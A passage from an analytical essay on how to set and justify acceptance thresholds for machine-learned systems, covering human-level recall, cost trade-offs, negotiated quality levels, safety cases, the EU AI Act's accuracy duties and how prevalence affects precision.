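| Relevant sentences that fit Rupp's template | 63% | 67% |
| Relevant sentences that fit Volere as requirements | 48% | 60% |
| Relevant sentences that fit Volere as supporting information | 52% | 40% |

These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary documents, because Peng and colleagues looked for good examples. The percentages also do not show whether a model could fail the requirements. For example, one model card states that a model for summarising text has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from human feedback, and Peng and colleagues turn this into a requirement that the model "shall" have these properties. The model is bound to satisfy this requirement, because they took it from a description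 of the model. If they treated a reported recall of 87 percent the same way, the threshold would be whatever the model had happened to reach.

Limitations are harder to convert into requirements. According to a data sheet for satellite images, the algorithm for detecting changes is not completely accurate. A requirement for 100 percent accuracy would misrepresent this limitation, and neither EARS nor Rupp's template has a natural place for it. Volere can include it as supporting information. Model cards and data sheets can therefore provide measures and some of the context, but someone who knows what the users need must set the acceptable values.

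### Who does the work and who writes the papers

The studies only partly support one possible explanation for the gap, that evaluation and specification belong to different professions and each leaves the question to the other. Data scientists choose the measures, and customers who know the consequences of an error often do not understand those measures. But the international survey found that data scientists and project leaders also do requirements work, which suggests that the divide is between developers and customers. None of the studies compares projects with and without a requirements engineer, so they cannot show that having one would have led to a threshold.

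Another possible reason is that people who know the context seldom write the papers. In Breda and colleagues' review, academics alone wrote 15 of the 23 papers, five came from work with industry and three from work with research centres. Only two papers concerned a particular field, the car industry. A method meant for every field cannot include the recall that a cancer clinic needs. Still, an author's employer is only a rough guide to what the author knows, since academics can study a company closely. More authors from industry may not be enough, because even people who know the context may not write down acceptable values, as the public-sector project showed.

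### What a model can reach and what its users need

The best-supported explanation is that nobody knows before training how well a model will perform. In a survey quoted by Vogelsang and Borg, Ishikawa and Yoshioka concluded that the usual practice of specifying a system at the start and inspecting it at the end does not work for learned systems, because nobody can estimate the achievable accuracy beforehand. Data scientists in the EXA project said that promising an outcome such as "increase accuracy by 5%" was nearly impossible, and that they could more realistically estimate how long an experiment would take. The manager at EXA called this unpredictability "the only pain" that no method had solved. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) similarly says that engineers have trouble writing testable requirements for vehicles because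 they seldom know the outcomes in advance.

This explains why a supplier would hesitate to sign a contract that names a threshold, but not the second shrug in Berry's anecdote, because those developers had already built their systems and could measure them. Users' needs do not depend on what a model can achieve. If a clinic needs 90 percent recall and the best available model has 80 percent, the clinic should reject the model. Berry's procedure also avoids the problem by measuring human experts before anyone builds the system. Choosing a threshold is also partly a value judgement, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues in its discussion of European law, and training another model will not settle it.

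### Ranking without a pass mark

Researchers often compare models on shared test sets called benchmarks. They can report that a new model beats an older one by a percentage point without deciding whether either is good enough for any purpose. Developers trained this way might never ask Berry's last question. Vogelsang and Borg mention advice from the AI researcher Andrew Ng that fits this habit. He recommends choosing a single number for each project to make progress easier to measure.

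None of these studies tests this explanation, so it remains conjecture. A researcher could test it by asking developers with different backgrounds how they decide when to stop improving a model. Ranking also does not rule out a pass mark. EXA had a clear reason to use a model that did better than its existing fraud detection, and Berry's own criterion ranks a system against people. Such a ranking helps a customer when it includes whatever the customer would otherwise use, which a benchmark that compares only new models leaves out.

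### One target under several names

Requirements engineers disagreed about acceptance criteria in ordinary software too. In a 2016 exchange in RE Magazine, the consultant Karol Frühauf argued that acceptance criteria are a checklist for a contract and have almost nothing to do with requirements. One item might be whether the supplier has delivered the training material. Suzanne Robertson replied that every requirement needs a "fit criterion", which divides possible solutions into those that meet the requirement and those that do not. Frühauf answered that only a vague requirement needs one, because if a requirement gives the exact colour value of a line on the screen, a fit criterion merely repeats it.

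By Frühauf's reasoning, the stop-sign task needs a fit criterion because nobody can make its requirement exact. But the term is easily confused with Kästner's "fit". Robertson's fit criterion is used to decide definitively whether a system meets a requirement, while Kästner uses "fit" for learned models because he thinks they have no specification to meet.

There is similar variety in the literature on learned systems. Bajraktari, Krause and Kücherer, in *Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, collected 58 quality requirements from earlier papers and merged them into 33, partly because different names described similar things. They also surveyed 12 employees of the German IT company adesso, interviewed four experts and designed a template, which two companies tried. They list a model's predictive performance among the non-functional requirements,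 which usually describe how well a system works. The experienced data scientist in Vogelsang and Borg's study considered it a functional requirement, which describes what a system does. A target such as "recall of at least 90 percent" could therefore appear under any of these headings:

| Source | Heading for the target |
|---|---|
| Data scientist interviewed by Vogelsang and Borg | Functional requirement |
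| Bajraktari and colleagues | Non-functional requirement |
| Villamizar and colleagues | Model goal |
| *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* | Model success criterion |
| Robertson, in RE Magazine | Fit criterion |
| Berry | Criterion for an acceptable value |

Such differences in terminology can hide relevant work. Berry's proposal is not among the 23 papers in Breda and colleagues' review, although it addresses specification more directly than most of them. Their search required "machine learning" or "deep learning" in the title, abstract or keywords. Berry's technical report uses only "artificial intelligence" in those fields. If the conference version uses the same words, the search could not have found it. The confusion of terms is well documented, but this one probable example does not show that it is the main reason the question stayed open.

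### The pedestrian in a wheelchair

Berry's criticism of a paper on pedestrian detection shows how researchers with the same concern can misunderstand each other. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that helps a car avoid pedestrians and might be required to locate a pedestrian to within half a metre. Rahimi and colleagues think it is difficult, if not impossible, to break this requirement down into ones that a tester can verify for the learned component.

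One proposal is to specify the concept "pedestrian" instead, using material from the Web to build a benchmark of what the concept covers. A resulting requirement might be that the detector must detect pedestrians on foot, on scooters and in wheelchairs. According to the proposal, a tester can then verify whether the detector correctly classifies a pedestrian in a wheelchair.

Berry cannot see why this requirement is more actionable than the one about half a metre, or how the paper derives it. He allows that a four-page limit may have kept out something essential, but he finds nothing in the paper that could serve as an actionable specification.

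If the specification must be enough to decide whether to accept the detector, Berry is right. The requirement that the detector be able to detect pedestrians in wheelchairs names no measure, acceptable value or set of images, so a detector that recognises one wheelchair user in a hundred meets it in a sense. The half-metre requirement at least limits the error in each answer, but not how often the detector may miss a pedestrian.

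But Rahimi and colleagues mainly wanted to find gaps in the data and the model. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, checking them against the requirement reveals the problem before anyone calculates recall. Berry's measures could miss it, because if one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses all of them can still have an overall recall of 99.5 percent. A specification could combine the two ideas by taking the groups from Rahimi and colleagues' method and the measure and threshold from Berry's. For instance, it could require at least 99 percent recall for each of the three groups on a test set with at least 1,000 people in each.

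Rahimi and Marsha Chechik, who had worked together on the earlier paper, soon worked with Hu, Salay and colleagues on a criterion that a tester could apply. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020) proposed using experiments on human perception to decide which changes to an image a model must tolerate. Berry cites this paper to support his view that an AI must mimic people, but he criticizes only the earlier one. A tester still could not use the 2020 criterion to decide how many wheelchair users a detector may miss.

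## Where acceptable values come from

Somebody has to choose Berry's thresholds, Kuwajima and colleagues' required percentages, and even the success rate demanded of a theorem prover. Berry allows any criteria that make sense to the stakeholders. But a customer who rejects a system because its recall is 98 percent when the specification requires 99 owes the supplier a reason for the 99, and a person injured by a system that passed may ask for one too. The reason can come from how well people do the task, how serious errors are, what the parties agree on, or what the law requires, and these reasons do not all justify the same thing.

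### What matching people justifies

Berry defends the human level on the grounds that if an AI does a life-critical task worse than people do, we are better off leaving the task to people. This supports only the conclusion that replacing people with a system at their level will not make the results worse on the measures in the document. The results may have been poor to begin with. If reviewers find 60 percent of the security flaws in a program, a tool that finds 61 percent beats them but still misses 39 percent.

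The conclusion also depends on which people we compare the tool with. In his 2026 article, Berry imagines a committee whose members find 85 percent of the correct answers on average, and he would be happy with any tool that finds more. If a tool falls too far below 85 percent, the engineers go back to searching by hand, and the shortfall they accept depends on how critical the task is. But he also assumes that the schedule lets several people do the task, side by side or in turn. Suppose two experts search separately and each has an 85 percent chance of finding any given item. If their misses are independent, both miss it with a probability of 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percent, so together they find 97.75 percent on average. A tool with 90 percent recall is better than one expert but worse than the two together. Two real experts would gain less, because they tend to overlook the same difficult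 items. Since "human level" could mean one expert or several, a specification should name the arrangement that the system would replace.

As Vogelsang pointed out, a system can be compared with experts other than the average one. The average fits a system that replaces whichever expert is on duty. The best expert is the right comparison if users could otherwise have had that expert's help. The worst expert's performance is the lowest that society already tolerates, since it lets that person drive or read scans. This last argument is weak for software, because a detector installed in a million cars repeats the same mistake in all of them, while one bad driver endangers only the people on a few roads.

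Time pressure also changes the figure. Hu and colleagues showed people each image for a fifth of a second, whereas a driver approaching a junction may have several seconds to notice the sign and would probably miss fewer. Berry suspects that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, have already produced accurate data for stop signs. Such data would come from people hurrying to reach a web page, who don't represent drivers or someone sorting images all afternoon well.

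### How well anyone knows the human level

Berry's figure of 99 percent for stop signs is a guess, and measured values are scarce. Berry notes in a footnote to the 2026 article that papers on tools for large searches rarely report how well people do the same task. Shen and colleagues' study, with thousands of participants, is unusual.

Even a measured value can be imprecise. An expert who finds 198 of 200 signs has a recall of 99 percent on those images. By the usual statistical calculation, the expert's recall on other similar images could be from about 96.4 to 99.9 percent. A system that finds 196 of the 200 might therefore be better or worse than this person in the long run. Testing more experts averages out personal differences but doesn't remove the uncertainty from using only 200 signs, so the evaluators need more images too.

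Using the same experts to build the gold set and supply the human figure can inflate the humanly achievable recall, because the gold set omits any sign that all of them miss. Suppose 100 images each contain one stop sign, but ten of the signs are so faded that no expert notices them. The gold set then lists 90 signs. If each expert working alone found 81 of these, the humanly achievable recall is calculated as 81/90, or 90 percent, although each expert found only 81 percent of all the signs.

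The error partly cancels when a system misses the same ten signs, since nobody counts them against it either. But the wrong labels would again lower a perfect detector's score. The evaluators would count ten of the 100 images it flags as false alarms and report a precision of 90 percent, which may well be below the experts' own.

A gold set can show that a system beats individual experts, but not that it beats their combined knowledge. Evaluators can reduce the problem by rechecking every image on which the system and the gold set disagree, because a person who overlooked a faded sign may well recognise it once somebody points to it. Some tasks have a better source of answers. Doctors can check a suspected tumour with a tissue sample, and engineers can check a doubtful photograph against a record of where the signs stand.

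### Systems that do better, and people who do badly

Human performance is a much weaker standard once better systems are available, because customers are then choosing between detectors, not between a detector and a person. Xu and colleagues found that models typically beat people on undistorted images. If people miss ten signs in 1,000 and the best detector on the market misses one, a customer who accepts a detector that only matches people gets nine more misses per 1,000 signs, for no reason except perhaps price.

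Recital 74 of the EU's AI Act says that a high-risk system's accuracy should be appropriate to its intended purpose and in line with the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a standard that changes over time. The state of the art can be too lenient. If the best available system finds 80 percent of tumours and doctors find 95 percent, replacing doctors with a system that matches the best one would make patients worse off. A customer can avoid this problem by comparing a system with the best alternative actually available to them, whether a person, a team or another product.

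Biased human practice causes two problems. In the first, people know what counts as a right answer but reach it more often for some groups than for others. An invented example has 1,000 skin cancers, 900 on light skin and 100 on dark skin.

| | Light skin (900) | Dark skin (100) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors find | 855 (95%) | 75 (75%) | 930 (93%) |
| System finds | 864 (96%) | 66 (66%) | 930 (93%) |

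The system matches the doctors' overall recall but does worse for the patients whom doctors already served worst. Separate thresholds for the two groups would catch this. But if the customer based those thresholds on the doctors' results, a recall of 75 percent on dark skin would be acceptable. A customer who wants 95 percent for everyone has to justify that target some other way, because no human in the example achieves it.

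The second problem is bias in the gold set. If a bank treats its past loan decisions as the right answers, and its staff turned down some applicants unfairly, a model with 100 percent recall and precision would reproduce those unfair decisions, and no threshold can fix that. Berry gives no method for keeping such bias out, so the people who build the gold set must decide what a fair answer is before anyone calculates a measure.

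### The price of a missed sign

If human-level recall is the minimum acceptable value, a system that falls slightly short of it fails, however much work it saves. Comparing costs can show whether the shortfall is worth accepting. One example is Berry's collector, with its 1,000 images and 200 stop signs.

| | Signs found | Signs missed | Images a person inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual search, recall 99% | 198 | 2 | 1,000 |
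| Collector with flawless vetting, recall 95% | 190 | 10 | 400 |

The collector misses eight more signs and saves 600 inspections. If one miss is as bad as k extra inspections, the collector is preferable when 8k < 600, or k < 75. If one inspection takes three seconds, 75 inspections take less than four minutes.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the prevalence, h the recall of people searching by hand, r the recall of the system, and S its summarization, the share of the input that nobody has to look at. For a system that finds fewer correct answers than people do, the system is preferable when

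k < S / (p × (h − r)).

For the collector, this is 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.04) = 75. If the system's recall is at least as high as people's and it saves any work, it is preferable no matter how serious a miss is. This is essentially Berry's criterion, which the cost rule extends to systems with lower recall than people.

Turned around, the rule produces a threshold:

r > h − S / (p × k).

| Cost of a miss, in inspections | Lowest acceptable recall, if the collector still returns 400 images |
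|---|---|
| 5 | 39% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 75 | 95% |
| 300 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% |

When a miss does serious harm, the threshold approaches the human level, so a customer who cares about little except misses can simply use that level. The amount of harm matters most when misses do little of it.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- Every miss costs the same, and ten misses cost ten times as much as one.
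- Inspecting an image takes as long in the collector's output as in the original store.
- The vetters make no mistakes, and people searching by hand keep up a recall of 99 percent through all 1,000 images.
- Building and running the collector costs nothing.
- False alarms by people searching by hand do no harm.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If people search with 99 percent precision, they return two images without a stop sign along with the 198 correct ones. If each false alarm is as bad as f inspections, the collector saves the equivalent of 600 + 2f inspections, and the break-even point rises from 75 to 75 + f/4. Ignoring false alarms therefore slightly understates the collector's advantage. Vetting mistakes have the opposite effect. If the vetters wrongly reject two of the 190 correct images, the collector misses ten more signs than people do, and the break-even point falls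 to 60.

Berry believes that vetting an image is usually faster than examining one in the original input. If it takes half as long, vetting 400 images takes as long as 200 ordinary inspections, and the break-even point is 100. If vetting is no faster but human recall is 97 percent, people would find only four more signs than the collector, and the break-even point would double from 75 to 150.

The calculation does not determine the loss from a miss. Berry would give recall a weight of 5 here, far below 75, which would make the collector an easy choice. That weight is the number of inspections needed to find another stop sign, so it estimates the loss well only if the engineers can replace a missed image with a new one. It does not include the harm to the detector if the missed images enter the training data with the wrong label.

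The calculation is more uncomfortable when the stakes are higher. The system from the first section returns 335 of 5,000 scans and finds 90 of 100 tumours. Suppose doctors reading every scan would find 95. If doctors vet the returned scans without error, using the system misses five more tumours and saves 4,665 readings. The system is then preferable if finding one more tumour is worth less than 933 readings, or about 78 hours of a doctor's time at five minutes per reading. Few hospitals would want to endorse such a figure publicly, but the saved time also has value, since doctors could spend it on other patients.

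A cost rule works best when the same organisation pays for the errors and for the work. In the self-driving car, nobody inspects images, and the engineers have to weigh missed signs against needless braking. A person crossing the road bears most of the risk from a missed sign, while the passengers and the drivers behind bear the risk from needless braking. The company that sets the threshold may bear little of either risk. It can still calculate how much needless braking to accept for each missed sign avoided, but the people at risk have no obvious reason to accept that figure unless someone has asked them.

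### Levels instead of exact figures

Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, recommend that developers and stakeholders negotiate acceptable values. They observe that stakeholders tend to want a classifier to be as accurate as possible. That aim suits a research competition, but a tester cannot check whether a system meets it. Because the parties may have no basis for agreeing on an exact figure early in a project, Maalej and colleagues propose that they agree on a quality level, similar to the letter on an energy label. In their example, Level 8 is a value from 80 to 89.9 percent, Level 9 is above 90 percent and Level 10 is above 98 percent. The first release of a product might need precision at Level 8 and recall at Level 9, and the second release would have to be one level higher on both.

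The staged targets help because nobody knows before training what a model can reach. A supplier can agree to a modest level first and a stricter one once there are results. Levels also spare the parties an argument about whether the target should be 93 or 94 percent when they have no evidence for either figure.

But the levels are coarsest where the differences matter most. A detector with 90.1 percent recall misses 99 signs in 1,000 and one with 97.9 percent misses only 21, yet both are at Level 9. Levels also don't eliminate borderline cases. The tumour system has a recall of exactly 90 percent, which in the example belongs to neither Level 8 nor Level 9. Bands based on the number of misses, each allowing half as many as the one below, would work better for dangerous tasks.

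Maalej and colleagues suggest finding the right level through the kind of failure analysis that engineers already carry out for aircraft and nuclear plants. The parties list the ways a prediction can go wrong, estimate how often each would happen and how severe it would be, and ask to whom a failure is acceptable and at what rate. Maalej and colleagues recommend observing users as well as interviewing them, because people's answers may differ from their behaviour. They leave open which levels are reasonable for which qualities.

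An agreement can justify a threshold to the people who made it, but it justifies little to anyone who was absent. A supplier who signed a contract for Level 9 recall cannot complain when the customer rejects Level 8. Maalej and colleagues mention a Google model for detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes. It was highly accurate in the laboratory but had serious problems in Thai hospitals, partly because it disrupted the nurses' work. If nurses had taken part in the negotiations, they might have asked for something other than higher accuracy.

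### A figure and the argument for it

The Fraunhofer institute IAIS, a German research organisation, wants developers to justify each figure in writing. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, present a catalogue that developers and outside assessors can use to examine an AI application. For reliability, the developers go through a fixed order of steps:

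1. They describe the inputs that the application should handle correctly.
2. They list the damage that wrong outputs could cause and decide which risks are acceptable.
3. They choose measures and give each a target interval, the range of values that they will accept.
4. They test the application and explain whether the results fall within the intervals.

The developers must justify the measures and the intervals based on the context of use and how critical the task is. This is very close to Berry's combination of measures, acceptable values and context, but the catalogue explicitly adds that, given the context, the developers must decide which risks they can accept before they choose the intervals.

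The catalogue rates the need for reliability as high if a wrong output could injure someone or cause major financial damage, as in detecting pedestrians, and medium if the damage would be moderate, as when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into furniture. There is no low rating because, Poretschkin and colleagues reason, if wrong outputs did hardly any damage, a program producing random outputs could replace the application.

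The catalogue contains no target values, so two teams could justify different intervals for the same task. Poretschkin and colleagues concede that something always gets lost when developers turn an aim such as "customer satisfaction" into numbers, and they advise using many measures so that nobody optimises the system for just one. If a system misses an interval, the developers have to document the deviation and somebody then has to decide how much it matters, so the system does not automatically fail.

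Safety engineers call a structured argument of this kind, together with its evidence, a safety case or assurance case. Some standards focus on how engineers should work. Berry cites Salay and Czarnecki's observation that ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, prescribes a collection of specifications for development processes and individual properties rather than a single complete specification for a self-driving vehicle. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires the developer to argue in a safety case that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists what the argument must cover but sets no minimum recall.

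Such an argument can produce a threshold for a component from a target for the whole car. Suppose the car must recognise 99.9 percent of stop signs and has a map that supplies nine out of ten signs the detector misses. The detector may then miss 1 percent of signs, because the map reduces the car's misses to 0.1 percent. If the map supplied only half of the missed signs, the detector could miss only 0.2 percent.

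An assessor can challenge a specific step in this argument. A temporary sign at roadworks is probably missing from the map and may also look unusual, so the map could fail in the same cases as the detector. If the specification gave only a threshold of 99 percent, the assessor would have no such step to challenge. However, a developer who wants to sell the car has a strong incentive to find the argument convincing, which is a reason to have somebody independent examine it. The argument also starts from 99.9 percent, a figure that must come from another source.

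### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI from 2024, sets detailed duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many safety components of regulated products and other systems used for sensitive purposes, such as identifying people remotely by their faces. Article 9, which covers risk management, comes closest to prescribing acceptance criteria. Paragraph 8, as given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose".

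Almost all of this has a counterpart in Berry's proposal. The metrics are his measures, the thresholds are his acceptable values, and the intended purpose is part of his context. The word "probabilistic" suggests that lawmakers did not expect a system to give the right output for every input. Requiring thresholds to be "prior defined" should prevent a provider from choosing them after seeing the results. But this may have little effect, because the paragraph doesn't seem to stop a provider from trying out a system informally, setting the threshold just below its score and then running the official test.

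According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use. Declaring a level does not make it appropriate, so a provider who truthfully states that a system finds 60 percent of tumours has met the duty to declare but may still fall short of the required accuracy.

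Neither article contains a number. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, makes the first choice of values. In discussing safety functions, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the intended purpose as determined by the provider. So the provider decides what the system is for, then chooses thresholds to suit that purpose. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it. Outside assessors and national authorities can review the provider's choices, but they have no official figure to compare them with.

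Standards could supply some of the missing detail. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on several subjects, including accuracy, according to its *General FAQ*. Once these standards are finished, a company that follows one can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The draft on accuracy provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page. It can therefore hardly state the recall that a tumour detector needs.

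In a white paper on these standards, Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards define the process and the evidence a provider must produce, while additional documents for each sector set the thresholds and acceptance criteria. This seems sensible, because radiology experts are better placed than a general AI committee to judge what rate of missed tumours is acceptable. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) similarly argues that robustness tests, measures and thresholds must fit the operating conditions, and it describes the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then as highly generic. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats the existence of accuracy documentation as a yes-or-no matter, but leaves the assessor to consider in context whether the thresholds suit the intended use.

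Providers do not yet have to follow these articles. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the standards were late, and the European Union postponed the duties in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

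Articles 9 and 15 would also apply differently to Berry's two kinds of example. In 2028, they would normally cover a tumour detector sold as a medical device, unless the Commission limits some of the duties because medical-device law already gives equal protection. They would not apply directly to the stop-sign detector, because the Act leaves road vehicles mostly to the EU's vehicle legislation.

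### Whose judgement the number contains

None of these sources produces a threshold from facts alone.

| Source of the threshold | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Human performance | Whether what these people achieve is good enough |
| Cost of errors | How many inspections a miss is worth |
| Negotiation | Who takes part and whose interests count |
| Safety case | The target for the whole system, and when the evidence is sufficient |
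| AI Act | Which level is appropriate and which risks are acceptable |

A threshold is therefore largely a preference expressed as a number. Measuring human recall more carefully will never show that human recall is good enough. But a specification that contains a threshold can still establish whether a system is correct. The specification of next_date also contains a choice, because somebody decided that the customer wanted the Gregorian calendar, and the function is still correct or incorrect once that choice is made. The two choices differ in how much harm they permit. A threshold for tumours allows a certain number of people to go undiagnosed, and nobody can tell in advance who they will be.

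Defenders of explicit thresholds can reply that a value judgement does less damage when it is written down, because other people can challenge it. A specification that demands only "90 percent recall" gives critics little to dispute. If the hospital also writes that it would rather miss one tumour than perform 933 readings, a patients' group can dispute that trade-off, and a radiologist can point out that a reading takes two minutes instead of five.

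This works only if the document records the reason for each number as well as the number. If a team writes down thresholds without a source, as happened in a triage project, a critic cannot tell whether they came from a measurement, a price or a guess. The people affected must also be able to see the document. Under Article 15, the provider declares the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which the hospital's staff may read but its patients probably will not. The article does not require the provider to explain there why that level of accuracy is appropriate.

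An exact figure is meant to be open to challenge, but its exactness can also discourage people from challenging it. The break-even point of 933 readings depends on the assumption that doctors would find 95 tumours in 100, yet it looks like a finding. If doctors would find only 91, the system misses one more tumour in 100 than they do, and the break-even point becomes 4,665 readings. If a hospital published both figures, its critics would see that the first thing to argue about is how well its own doctors read scans.

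## What the description of the context must state

How well a hospital's own doctors read scans is one of many facts about the context that can decide whether a system is acceptable. Berry gives no general list of such facts, but his examples and later work suggest what one would contain:

- The population of inputs and the prevalence of the class being sought, because precision and the amount of vetting depend on them.
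- The operating conditions, such as weather, lighting and the type of camera, because a system that does well in one mix of conditions may do badly in another.
- What happens to each output, who can correct it and how quickly, because a false alarm that a person removes in a few seconds does less harm than one that makes a car brake.
- The cost of a miss and of a false alarm, and who bears each, because the parties need this to trade one measure against another and to know whom to ask.
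- What people would do without the system, and how well, because a system with modest results may still be better than the present arrangement.
- The changes that end the acceptance, because a test result holds only for conditions like those of the test, and somebody has to know when to test again.

### The same system with fewer signs

Berry's collector, the stop-sign finder used to gather training images, has a recall of 95 percent. It returned 210 of the 800 images without a sign, so its false-alarm rate is 26.25 percent. Suppose the engineers now run it on photographs of country roads, of which only 2 percent show a stop sign, and neither rate changes. Of 1,000 images, 20 contain a sign and 980 do not, so

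signs found = 0.95 × 20 = 19,

false alarms = 0.2625 × 980 ≈ 257,

precision = 19 / (19 + 257) ≈ 7 percent.

| In 1,000 images | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Signs found | 190 of 200 | 19 of 20 |
| False alarms | 210 | 257 |
| Precision | 47.5% | 6.9% |
| Images vetted for each sign found | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| Images to search by hand for each sign | 5 | 50 |

If the specification required a precision of at least 40 percent, the same collector would pass with the first set of images and fail with the second. Rejecting it would be a mistake, because it saves a larger share of the work on the second set than on the first. In a car, the same drop in precision would mean more than 13 false signals to stop for every true one.

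Even a better detector loses precision when prevalence falls. A detector with 99 percent recall and 99 percent precision at a prevalence of 20 percent has a false-alarm rate of 0.25 percent. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be 89 percent at a prevalence of 2 percent and 44 percent at 0.2 percent. Most of what a car's camera records contains no stop sign, so a required precision means little unless the specification also states the prevalence.

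*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports how 11 teams' systems performed in a competition to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. About 12 percent of the test images showed such changes. With recall set at 90 percent, the best system had a precision of 32 percent. Its precision fell to 3.5 percent when the organisers drew samples with one positive image for every 100 negative ones, a ratio they considered closer to routine check-ups. A hospital that knew only the first figure would expect about two false alarms for each real finding, but would get about 28.

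### Rates that do not stay fixed

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when prevalence changes. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) shows how far this assumption can be trusted, using a program that scans market prices for sudden moves and treats each one as a sign of an economic announcement. Official calendars show which announcements were real.

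| Dates the program searched | Share with a real announcement | Events reported | False events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings of the US central bank | 100% | 126 | 0 |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 122 | 11 (9%) |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 596 | 487 (82%) |

Averaging the precision on the first two sets of dates would have given an estimate of about 95 percent for the third. The actual figure was 18.3 percent, and the formula that connects precision with prevalence gave 17.7 percent. But Huang and colleagues put the third set's own recall into the formula. The program had found 90 percent of the central bank's announcements and only about two thirds of the others. With a recall of 90 percent, the formula would have predicted a precision of about 23 percent, still far closer to the actual figure than 95 percent.

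Medical researchers call such changes the spectrum effect. Patients at a specialist clinic and people at a general check-up differ in more than how many are ill, so a test may also detect a different share of the illnesses in each group. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones. About a third of the meta-analyses showed a significant link between prevalence and a test's error rates. For each extra percentage point of prevalence, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. If the collector behaved like these tests, its false-alarm rate on the country roads would be between 17 and 24 percent, and its precision between 7 and 10 percent. The change in prevalence would still account for nearly all of the drop in precision.

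People also search differently when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of how people search for common and rare targets. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer that there was none, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. In some of the experiments the paper cites, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. The average shift toward answering "none" may be exaggerated, because small studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was also smaller when people were not told after each answer whether they were right, as is usual at work.

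This affects the collector's vetters. At a prevalence of 20 percent, almost half of the images they check contain a sign, but on the country roads only one in 14 does. If the vetters wrongly rejected 30 percent of the signs there, recall after vetting would fall from 95 to 66.5 percent. A person searching the whole store by hand would see a sign in only one image in 50 and might miss even more. Evaluators therefore have to measure both the vetters and the people searching by hand at the prevalence they will meet.

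### A list of conditions, and how often each occurs

Engineers of self-driving vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system must work, such as kinds of road, weather and times of day. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a specification must also state how often each condition occurs, and illustrates this with a system that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A customer in Germany has been promised 90 percent accuracy and hires two careful testers. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, measures 94 percent and would accept the system. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86 percent and would reject it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 percent.

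Kuwajima and colleagues specified a share of the test data for each combination of weather and time of day, which becomes unmanageable with dozens of conditions. Wiesbrock asks the customer and the developer to state only how common each condition is on its own and which conditions affect one another, such as rain reducing the number of pedestrians. A program then calculates how often each combination should occur, and testers draw cases at those frequencies. They can also reweight old results to match the agreed frequencies, provided they have tested every combination that matters.

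If testers choose cases in proportion to how often each condition occurs, they get few cases of rare and dangerous conditions. If snow makes up 1 percent of the domain, a test with 1,000 cases contains only about ten with snow. The specification therefore has to name the conditions that need their own threshold, and testers need extra cases for those conditions. Wiesbrock also asks the specification to name the groups of people that need their own threshold.

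### From a concern to something observable

Weather and prevalence are fairly easy to name, but stakeholders often have vaguer concerns about how a system will change their work. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for turning these concerns into "constructs", defined properties, behaviours or outcomes that an evaluator can look for.

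The evaluators gather concerns from interviews, workshops and documents, group them, and define a construct for each group. They then describe how the system might cause the outcome in question, what somebody could observe if it did, and whether the model's outputs are enough to show it or somebody has to watch people using the system. They record all this in a context brief, along with the people involved, the points at which they make decisions, the constraints on their work and whatever is still uncertain.

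The example is a publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees. It wants to use a system that ranks applicants for Rail Operations Controller, a safety-critical job. Human resources staff can also ask a chatbot about the applicants.

| Stakeholders' concern | Construct |
|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or make extra work? | Productivity |
| Do employees rely on it too much and lose important skills? | Over-reliance |
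| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity |

The sample brief describes a risk of over-reliance, because staff have many applications and little time, and have begun to trust the top-ranked applicants by default. The chatbot's summary may also influence their view of an applicant before they read the application. Testing the ranking model alone would not show any of this, so the evaluators would need to find out how often staff override the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records it.

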